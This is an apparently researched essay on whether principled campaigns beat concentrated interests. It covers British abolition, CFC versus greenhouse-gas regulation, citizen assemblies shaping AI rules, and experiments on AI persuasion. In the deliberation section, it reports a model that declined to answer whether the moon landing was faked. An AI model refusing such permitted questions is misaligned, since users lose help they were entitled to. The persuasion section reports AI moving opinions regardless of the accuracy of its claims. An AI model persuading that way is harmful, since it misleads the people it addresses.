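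Little of the 1.78% was government spending. Patrols, courts and diplomacy cost 0.05% a year, and the compensation averaged 0.09%. The largest items were the business that Britain gave up in the slave trade, at 0.55%, and lost exports to the West Indies, at 0.54%. Both figures depend on a guess about how trade would have grown without abolition. The published items add up to 1.95%, and they match the total only if the 0.17% for lost exports to West Africa is left out. That item may overlap with the goods that British merchants sold to slave traders. The cost was certainly large, but the estimate is not precise to two decimal places.

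Kaufmann and Pape doubt that sympathy for Africans was enough for people to accept such a cost. The Dissenters saw slavery as part of a wider corruption at home. The Church of England collected tithes from them, and the law barred them from universities and many public offices. In the colonies, planters persecuted their missionaries while Anglican clergy condoned it. Opposing slavery was therefore also a way for Dissenters to fight their own mistreatment, and their fear of divine punishment made the money seem unimportant.

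The Dissenters could make governments listen because British elections were close. From 1835 to 1857 the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4% to 16% of the vote, less than the Dissenters' share of the electorate. In 1841 the government proposed to cut the duties that kept out foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Thirty-three of its own members of Parliament deserted it, and the government fell. An attempt to withdraw the naval patrols against the slave trade failed in 1850. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) cites Gwee and Tan's study of the votes on ending the patrols, which found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for keeping them.

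The abolitionists lost when a popular movement opposed them. The sugar duties cost British consumers at least £5 million a year, and in 1846, after public agitation for free trade, Parliament began to equalise the duties on colonial and foreign sugar. Cheap slave-grown sugar then entered Britain, and the number of enslaved people shipped from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 a year.

### The resistance of enslaved people

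Enslaved people also took up arms for their own freedom. In 1791 they revolted in Saint-Domingue, a rich French sugar colony, and in 1804 the victors founded Haiti. EBSCO's *Act on the Abolition of the Slave Trade in the British Empire* credits these revolts with convincing many in Parliament that ending the slave trade was in Britain's interest. It is unclear whether they brought abolition sooner, because revolution in those years also frightened conservatives into blocking abolition bills.

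The Jamaican revolt had a more visible effect. At the end of December 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people stopped work and rose against the planters. Planter-led militias killed hundreds of them, burned Methodist and Baptist chapels, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. In 1832 Thomas Buxton, who had succeeded Wilberforce in Parliament, warned the Commons of civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. The rebels had made slavery more dangerous to keep, whatever anyone thought of its morality. They had this leverage partly because planters could not grow sugar without them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would take that kind of leverage away from workers.

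The reprisals mattered too, because they outraged British Methodists and Baptists in the year when many of them could vote for the first time. This effect depended on a public that already cared about slavery. Earlier revolts in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823 had not brought emancipation. The Jamaican revolt probably made emancipation come sooner, but the revolt and the Reform Act came within six months of each other, so nobody can say with confidence whether emancipation would have passed in 1833 without the revolt.

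### How the case does on the four checks

The 1807 act clearly passes the check on opposition, because the West India interest fought it for nearly twenty years and received no compensation. The 1833 act passes it less clearly, because the owners accepted terms that paid them. Bennett and Anson mention that George Hibbert, a London merchant and leading slave owner, had lobbied for emancipation with compensation.

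Both laws bound people and Britain enforced them, though it took decades to stop the wider trade. Parliament made slave trading punishable by fourteen years' transportation in 1811 and declared it piracy in 1824. Foreign slavers avoided the British patrols by changing flags, and between 1811 and 1860 about 2.25 million more captives reached the Americas. Eltis estimates that without British pressure about 290,000 more would have arrived. Cuba, the last big importer, banned the trade in 1867. In *Slave Trade on Trial*, Martinez argues that people who thought the trade unconscionable wiped it out deliberately, and rejects the view that it ended naturally as industry grew.

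Williams's industrial capitalists are the main candidates for a rival interest behind abolition, but the trade figures are strong evidence against his explanation of the 1807 ban on the slave trade. Sugar growers in India and Egypt gained from the planters' losses, though Kaufmann and Pape give them no part in the campaign. Some doubt remains about whether a rival interest drove emancipation in 1833.

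The reform also lasted. France abolished colonial slavery in the 1790s and restored it within a decade, but Britain never restored it. Planters did, however, bring hundreds of thousands of indentured workers from India to their plantations.

Abolition therefore does well on the checks, but it depended heavily on luck. Kaufmann and Pape think Britain would almost certainly not have accepted such costs without favourable politics at home. In the United States, where slave owners were far richer and more powerful, similar moral arguments did not end slavery without a civil war. In Callander's terms, the West India interest had money but few voters, and the colonies had no seats in Parliament. Kaufmann and Pape chose this case because it was the most expensive they could find, and they know of no other that clearly qualifies, so the case cannot show how often moral campaigns succeed.

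The campaign was also slow, taking 46 years from the committee's first meeting to the 1833 act. In 1792 the Commons resolved to end the slave trade by 1796, but the trade continued until 1807. British ships were carrying roughly 40,000 captives a year at the time of the resolution, so the eleven-year delay meant that they transported more than 400,000 people, although foreign ships would have taken some of them if Britain had stopped. The abolitionists could lose eleven times and try again because the harm they opposed continued from year to year.

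## Two historical cases compared: CFCs and greenhouse gases

Governments agreed to a treaty cutting production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, 13 years after the first scientific warning about them. Governments have known for much longer than 13 years that greenhouse gases warm the planet, yet the United States Congress has never set a binding national limit on carbon dioxide.

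As Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, CFCs and greenhouse gases both come from many countries, stay in the atmosphere for a very long time and do harm that no country can stop alone. Scientists discovered both dangers, and industry disputed both. Comparing the two cases may help explain why industry gave way on CFCs but held out on greenhouse gases, although a single pair of cases cannot show which of their many differences decided the outcome.

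### From the first warning to the end of CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In 1971 researchers had estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

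DuPont had about half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that the company asked Congress to wait two or three years while the industry paid for more research. DuPont warned that businesses linked to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. One of its executives told senators that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative".

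Consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before the research was finished, and in 1975 the makers of Johnson Wax announced that they would stop using CFCs in their sprays. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most aerosol uses in 1978. By one estimate, DuPont and other American producers lost 20% of the world market through the ban, because European governments let their own companies carry on.

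The campaign then lost momentum. The National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. But in 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, much faster than anyone had predicted. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs.

A year later more than sixty countries met in Montreal. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries agreed to halve their CFCs by 1998. Developing countries got ten extra years, and the treaty included trade sanctions to discourage cheating. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs entirely, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. By the time Sunstein wrote, world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

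### Whether science or profit moved DuPont

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits an **epistemic community**, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and of what to do about it. He drew on more than 35 interviews and on United Nations and State Department files. In his account, atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Their greatest achievement was influencing the United States government and DuPont, whose decisions then changed the options open to everyone else. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members he identified. They include Rowland, Molina, Robert Watson of NASA and two senior State Department officials, so some of these experts held government power themselves.

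The events of March 1988 fit this account well. On 4 March DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile study of the company. On 15 March a scientific panel that NASA had set up reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, was the panel's only industry member. He and a colleague recommended that the company get out of CFCs, and senior managers agreed within a week. DuPont announced its decision on 24 March. One of its officials later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week.

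Maxwell and Briscoe think nobody had to persuade DuPont to support limits on CFCs, because it had already made that decision in 1986 for commercial reasons. The most common CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and their prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face fewer competitors. Customers would not pay that while they could still buy the cheaper CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to take CFCs off the market. Dialogue Earth reports that the company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty, and that the head of its CFC division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market". A DuPont manager later told MIT Sloan Management Review, in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, that in his industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

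But profit doesn't explain when DuPont changed its mind. It had identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, and CFC margins were already thin. Yet in 1980 it helped organise a lobby against the EPA's plan to extend the ban beyond aerosols, and it later stopped paying for research on substitutes. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, found that the company's management stayed consistent while its policy changed, which rules out new leadership as the reason.

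Between 1980 and 1986, scientists found the ozone hole, and strict American regulation of CFCs became more likely. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs thought such regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont followed its interests, but those had changed because the beliefs of scientists and an alarmed public had created a threat of regulation that made CFC substitutes worth selling.

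Haas's account also has a timing problem. When DuPont changed its position in 1986, scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs or natural causes had produced the ozone hole. Aircraft measurements that pointed strongly to chlorine came only after the Montreal signing. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the frightening image of a hole in the sky moved politicians before the experts agreed, and that the treaty needed the image, the science and the commercial incentive.

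After 1987, the companies influenced what governments asked for. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how DuPont expanded production of HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs, while its British rival ICI moved faster to HFCs, which do not damage it at all. European governments then argued for an early end to some of the substitutes DuPont was selling, except for France, home of Atochem, which had also chosen HCFCs. But the companies' influence had limits. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted HCFCs over DuPont's objections.

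### What the government counted

Sunstein gives more weight to the American government's calculations. In the late 1980s the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It expected benefits of $1,373 billion even if no other country joined. He reports that a similar study by Reagan's economic advisers settled a dispute within the administration. If he is right, the treaty passed largely because its expected benefits to Americans far exceeded its costs.

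Those sums relied on an implicit value judgement. Most of the deaths lay far in the future, some as late as 2165, and economists reduce the value of future benefits by a yearly percentage called a discount rate. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $370,000 today at a rate of 1%, but only about $7,600 at 5%. The officials chose a relatively low rate, which Sunstein acknowledges can indicate some concern for later generations. Officials who cared less about future Americans would have chosen a higher rate and estimated a smaller net benefit.

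### Greenhouse gases in the United States

Climate change became a political issue soon after the ozone hole did. In 1989 oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which questioned the science and stressed the cost of cutting emissions until it closed in 2002. The United States ratified a climate treaty in 1992, but only after its negotiators had kept binding limits out of it.

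In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge President Reagan to seek strong action on ozone. In 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from limits in the same period. The Montreal Protocol, which gave poorer countries ten extra years, would have failed the second condition. In December 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level and required no cuts from China or India. President Clinton's administration signed it but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

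A unanimous vote is weak evidence of the coalition's power, because senators with no coal or oil to defend also voted for it. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whom Sunstein cites as careful and influential, put the most likely cost of Kyoto to the United States at $325 billion, with a range of $91 billion to $852 billion. Sunstein concludes that, according to leading analyses, Kyoto was a bad deal for the country whichever party was in power. But industry helped shape that perception. An industry-funded study by the forecasting firm WEFA predicted the loss of 2.4 million jobs and an annual cost of $2,700 per household. Sunstein considers these figures wildly inflated and says they were widely publicized. WEFA had also prepared a report for the Global Climate Coalition in 1996.

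Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, argues that nobody can meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change. His objection matters most for rare catastrophes, where the result depends on guesses about how likely and how bad they are. Anyone who tried to weigh the cost of an AI rule against a small chance of mass death would have the same trouble.

Congress came closest to pricing carbon in June 2009, when the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212, according to Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*. The bill would have capped total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Senate leaders gave up on it in 2010 without a vote.

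Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress about climate change between 2000 and 2016. Annual spending never exceeded $50 million from 2000 to 2006, then reached $362 million in 2009, more than 9% of all federal lobbying spending that year. Over the whole period, electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and transport companies $252 million, far more than environmental groups and renewable energy firms.

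These sums include spending by companies on every side, not just opponents, because Brulle found the lobbying reports by searching for terms such as "carbon" and "cap and trade". He cites research showing that utilities with many gas-fired plants lobbied for the bill, while those with many coal-fired plants lobbied against it. Some companies joined both a coalition that supported climate legislation and one that opposed it, perhaps to ensure that any law that passed would be acceptable to them. In another study Brulle cites, policymakers named the lobbying as a major reason for the bill's defeat. The timing also fits Olson's theory, because companies spent the most when they had the most to lose.

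In 2022 Congress tried a different approach with the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered roughly $370 billion, much of it in tax credits, for things like wind and solar power, electric cars and factories to make them. It put a charge on some methane emissions but no price on carbon dioxide. The act was close to what Rodrik calls a policy innovation, since it gave companies and their workers a reason to defend it. Much of the new factory investment went to districts with Republican representatives, although no Republican had voted for the act.

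The defence of the credits was weak. In 2025 several Republicans from those districts asked their leaders to keep them, but most of these Republicans then voted for the law that ended the credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and battery storage lasted longer. A government can end a subsidy more easily than it can reverse a lasting change in what an industry makes. By the time a new government might have wanted to bring back CFCs, manufacturers had redesigned their products without them.

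### Why the outcomes differed

| Feature | CFCs | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Main producers | Fewer than half a dozen large chemical companies | Oil, coal and power companies, carmakers, farms and anyone who burns fuel |
| Estimated American cost of the treaty | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Price of substitutes | Five to ten times higher, but a small part of a refrigerator's price | Dearer energy for nearly everyone in the 1990s |
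| Businesses that gained from limits | The largest CFC producers | Mostly other companies, such as renewable energy firms |
| Harm that people could picture | Skin cancer and a hole in the sky | Slow warming |
| Time to a binding American limit | Four years, for spray cans | No national limit on carbon dioxide by 2026 |

The cost to users may be the most important row. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs. A substitute at ten times the price would add $18, which few buyers would notice. Fuel is a much larger share of what people pay to drive or heat a house. One Energy Department study projected that the Kyoto Protocol would raise electricity prices by 20% to 86% by 2010. CFC users could also often do without a substitute. Electronics firms began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them, and DuPont lost the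 most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

The later case of HFCs helps to separate the effect of the type of harm from that of the industry's structure. HFCs do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol, and in 2022 the Senate approved the change by 69 votes to 27. DuPont had again supported limits, the MIT Sloan Management Review article reports. The harm was climate change, but a small group of chemical companies made the gases and could sell replacements, and the politics looked much more like those of CFCs. This suggests that Americans did not need to fear skin cancer for their government to act, and that Congress can limit a greenhouse gas when its producers stand to gain.

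### How the cases do on the four checks

The Montreal Protocol does well on two of the checks. It binds its members, backed by trade sanctions, and it has lasted and grown stricter. It does less well on opposition, because DuPont had changed sides a year before the signing, though European producers were still resisting. It does worst on rival interests, because DuPont expected to profit from CFC substitutes.

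The American aerosol ban of 1978 is a smaller victory but better evidence for the power of ideas. DuPont fought the ban, lost a lot of business, and had no replacement ready to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe describe no industry that campaigned for the ban. The EPA enforced it, and later rules went further. But people gave up very little to get it because, as Sunstein notes, spray cans were not central to anyone's life.

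American climate policy provides little evidence about whether ideas can prevail over concentrated interests. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and the cap-and-trade bill never became law. The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act mostly paid companies rather than restricting them, and renewable energy firms gained from it. Congress undid part of it within three years.

### Which case frontier AI resembles

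Frontier AI looks most like CFCs in having few producers. A regulator could inspect all of them, and the United States is home to most of the leading ones, much as it accounted for nearly half of CFC use in the mid-1970s. But once a developer has published a model, anyone can copy it, which was not true of a CFC factory.

How the costs compare depends on the rule. If a model costs a billion dollars to train, safety tests costing a hypothetical $20 million would add 2%, much as the more expensive refrigerant added little to the price of a refrigerator. A rule that halted training or capped computing power would be more like a limit on oil. It would hurt developers, their suppliers and investors, and every business that had come to rely on better models. As Callander would predict, opposition to such a rule will grow the longer it is delayed. On this comparison, campaigners for testing have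 better prospects than campaigners for a pause.

AI differs from CFCs in its expected profits. In 1986 CFCs were an old product with poor margins, and DuPont knew roughly what it would sell instead. AI developers are defending a young business that they expect to grow enormously, and nobody has a safer frontier model that would do the same work and sell at a higher price. If one developer found a way to build such a model, it might want governments to ban the less safe ones, as DuPont wanted them to ban CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe call such an alliance a coalition of "the green and the greedy" and advise regulators to look for companies that would gain from a rule. In AI, these might include firms that sell safety audits and developers that already test more than their rivals. Falkner's history suggests that such allies would then try to shape the next rule to favor their own products.

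Experts also agree less about AI risk than they did about CFCs. The 1988 panel could measure ozone and compare the results with earlier readings, and DuPont's own scientist took part. Researchers have no comparable way to measure the risk that an AI system escapes control, and they disagree widely about how large it is. An AI accident could alarm the public as the ozone hole did, but it might not show which rule would have prevented it, whereas the hole showed scientists which chemicals to examine.

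Foreign competition is also a greater obstacle to AI rules than it was to limits on CFCs. Opponents of AI rules already often argue that China would be free to do what Americans could not, the argument that stopped Kyoto in the Senate. The Montreal negotiators dealt with foreign competition by giving poorer countries extra time and money, together with the trade sanctions. Advanced chips might provide similar leverage, because few companies make them. But poorer countries had little to lose by giving up CFCs once others paid for the change, whereas a government that sees AI as a source of military power would want far more in return for limiting it.

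## Experiments on citizen deliberation and on persuasion

Many questions about AI, such as whether a chatbot should give its opinion on a political dispute, depend on values. Experts cannot answer them in the way that chemists who studied CFCs could tell governments which products to ban. Since 2023 companies and governments have run experiments in which members of the public consider these questions.

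### Public rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a model compares pairs of possible answers, picks the one that better fits a principle, and learns to give answers like it. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write such a list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise.

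The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region, but left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and propose their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates and any that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant.

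Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one about twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored above about 0.72. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.67 and be dropped, even though 87% of all participants supported it. A statement that 86% of each group agreed with would score 0.74 and be kept.

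*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI, but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring softens majority rule only for minorities that the software identifies as groups, and blind users, for instance, had no separate score.

About half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI usable for people with disabilities. The public's rules more often described good behaviour, while Anthropic's tended to forbid bad behaviour.

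Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public's model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did equally well in language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle.

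Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. The participants could influence only how a chatbot talks. Nobody asked them how fast Anthropic should build stronger models or who should inspect them, the questions where the company has the most at stake.

Meta ran a larger exercise with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. It used **deliberative polling**, in which a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the questionnaire again. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. Majorities accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or sound human, as long as users know about it. Meta was free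 to ignore the results. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, with companies including Meta, Oracle and PayPal.

### An AI that drafts common ground

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether an AI could help people who disagree write a shared position. They trained the system, which they named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate, to write statements that groups would rate highly. People in Britain wrote their opinions on a social or political question, and the AI drafted a statement for the group, then revised it in response to the members' criticisms.

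The project had 5,734 participants in total. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups became less divided after the AI's mediation, but not after only exchanging opinions.

A system trained to win approval may learn to write statements so vague that everyone accepts them but no regulator could enforce them. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that software should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate, not replace them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, notes that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well such tools perform. The participants also had no large financial stake in the answer. An Nvidia executive and a translator who has lost work to AI might find less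 common ground.

### Taiwan's assembly and its law on scam advertisements

By 2024 scammers were buying many advertisements on Taiwanese social media, some with AI-made videos of famous people. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, later recalled that Taiwan ruled out censorship and texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do.

On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 small groups for a deliberative poll. According to Tang, participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could advance. Besides fraud, the subjects included false information, deepfakes and forged media, according to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

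According to *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, the official report by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, participants' support for most policies was near 90% before the discussion and fell a little afterward. Support for heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI, for example, went from 90% to 86%. Support for requiring platforms to disclose their algorithms fell much more, from 83% to 56%, perhaps because people heard for the first time that disclosure could also help scammers. The sample was not typical of Taiwan, since 88% had been to college.

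In July 2024 Taiwan passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. According to *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, the act requires Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging company LINE to verify who places and pays for each advertisement, show users that information, and remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of an official notice. A platform that fails to do so may have to compensate victims. Fines run up to about $345,000, and the government can slow or block the service of a serious offender.

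The ministry overstated the assembly's role in May 2024 when it announced, in *Minister of Digital Affairs Audrey Tang Attended the Copenhagen Democracy Summit*, that the assembly's consensus had become Articles 30 to 32 of the draft law, which contain most of these duties. Taiwan had already passed a law in 2023 that made platforms verify advertisers of financial products. In April 2023, Taipei Times (2023) reported a call for the digital ministry to make Google and Meta take down scam advertisements. In its report on the assembly, the ministry describes the assembly as corresponding to a draft that the cabinet had recently proposed, and it lists no poll results on the identity of advertisers.

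The assembly may still have shaped one detail of the final law, which includes digital signatures as a method of verification. Four days after the assembly met, a ministry speaker said in a conversation published by SayIt (2024) that the citizens favoured digital signatures and more oversight of paid messages. The assembly also gave the government evidence that the public would support tough rules, which may have helped in parliament, but nobody has measured how much.

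The law changed Meta's behavior. Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reports, from internal company documents, that Meta estimated verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and might reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, so it decided to do this only where a law required it. After the 2023 law, Meta asked for more time and did not satisfy the regulators. In July 2024 it voluntarily promised to fight fraud, but scam advertisements kept appearing, as Taipei Times (2024) reported. Regulators then told it to expect a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its whole profit in Taiwan, and the company hurried to comply before the deadline.

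According to the ministry, advertisements for investment scams fell by 96% and impersonations by 94%. In Meta's own tests, verification alone immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29%. Both figures could be right, because Taiwan also scans advertisements with its own AI and lets citizens report them. The ministry fined Meta four times in 2025, for a total of about $590,000. The rules were still in force in September 2026, when the ministry announced new demands on the platforms in *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*.

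On the four checks, Taiwan's law is clearly binding and has lasted two years so far. The strength of the opposition is harder to judge, because the ministry says platforms told it during the drafting that they were willing to comply, while the documents show Meta resisting such rules around the world. Google's rival interest may also have made the law easier to pass, since Google had begun verifying its advertisers in 2020 and the rule therefore cost it less than it cost Meta.

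Meta faced the same demand in Japan and Hong Kong and avoided it. In Japan, its staff identified the most common searches for scams in its public database of advertisements, ran them and deleted what they found, so that regulators who checked would see fewer scams. Japan did not impose the rule. In Hong Kong, the company helped regulators draft a voluntary charter, and a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that it contained no new commitments. Meta's documents also show that when Taiwan blocked an advertisement, the company's software showed it more often to people in other countries. The Taiwanese public got the protection it wanted, partly at the expense of people who had no such law.

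### The French climate convention

France gave a much larger task to a citizens' assembly of 150 people chosen by lot. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they met to find ways of cutting French greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice", according to the official account from CESE, the public body that ran the convention. They produced 149 proposals. The final report, Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2020), records that 95% of the valid votes were in favour.

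President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations. He rejected three and repeated the promise for the other 146, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*.

| What happened to the proposals | LSE | Carbone 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted as written | 20% | 12% |
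| Adopted in modified or partial form | 51% | 70% |
| Not adopted | 29% | 17% |

The first count comes from the London School of Economics briefing *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, and the second from the consultancy Carbone 4. They disagree about how many proposals the government dropped, probably because one analyst may call a very weak measure partial adoption and another may call it a rejection. The LSE briefing concludes that the convention had more influence than people generally assume, whereas Carbone 4 thinks the outcome fell far short of expectations. On either count, the government adopted no more than a fifth of the proposals as the citizens wrote them.

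The changes often removed the provisions that would have bound companies. The citizens wanted firms to receive public aid only if their emissions improved, but Réseau Action Climat (2021), a network of climate campaigners, found no such condition in the bill. They also wanted labels showing the environmental impact of products, and the bill made these depend on an evaluation of trials, according to a table on the convention's website. The government postponed compulsory renovation of homes and a levy on nitrogen fertiliser. The citizens had asked for a crime of "ecocide", meaning grave damage to nature, and got a lesser offence. They later rated the government's response on ecocide 2.7 out of 10, Natura Sciences reports.

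Industry took little notice of the convention at first. The Observatoire des multinationales writes in *Who's after the French Citizens' Climate Convention* that companies began an all-out lobbying effort once the proposals appeared and Macron renewed his promise. The Observatoire is a critic of big business, and its account is hostile. Eurasia Review's *French Climate Bill Draws Fire After Government Snubs Citizens' Convention* names the car, aviation and food industries. Campaigners told the German broadcaster DW that the government had given in to these industries, particularly on transport.

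Lobbying is not the only possible explanation. The LSE briefing found that the government preferred proposals based on incentives to those based on regulation, which could reflect pressure from industry or the government's own dislike of regulation. An environment ministry official described the disagreement with the citizens over ecocide as open. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether proposals that industry fought did worse than unopposed proposals of the same kind.

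The French result is more typical than Taiwan's. *Empowerment and disempowerment in climate assemblies* (Galván Labrador and Zografos, 2024) observes that climate assemblies have struggled to influence policy. When Taiwan's assembly met, the government already wanted to act against a few foreign companies over a harm that voters could see on their phones. The French citizens took on industries that employ voters all over the country. In Callander's terms, those industries had numbers and coverage as well as money.

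A referendum would have bound the French government more firmly than Macron's promise did. In Ireland, citizens' assemblies discussed same-sex marriage and abortion, and voters then approved changes on both in referendums in 2015 and 2018. But neither change cost an industry much, and companies could spend money campaigning in a referendum on car use or AI.

### How much better AI persuades than people do

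Money can buy persuasion, and AI may have made it much cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June 2026, reports four experiments with 6,923 British participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not learn whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

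The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a £1,000 prize.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion against the control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
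| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Talking to an AI moved opinion by about 13 points on average. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. None of the 275 humans had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Some debaters were coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

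The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

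Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers asked again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. They also could not detect any effect on a new donation.

### The better argument or the larger budget

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that people moved further when an AI persuader's claims were true, as we would expect if AI helped the better argument. Across their experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was also almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was wrong. Other experiments cited in the paper found that AI can talk people both out of conspiracy theories and into them.

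This favors whoever can afford the most persuasion, even if their case is weak. A company with a poor argument against safety tests could give an AI thirty plausible claims to make. AI developers have a further advantage because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

On the other side, some of the models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, though others did far worse. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already misleading, so an AI that misleads less than the usual leaflet could leave voters better informed. Cheap persuasion could also help poor groups more than rich ones. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. A small charity that could never afford that might be able to afford an AI.

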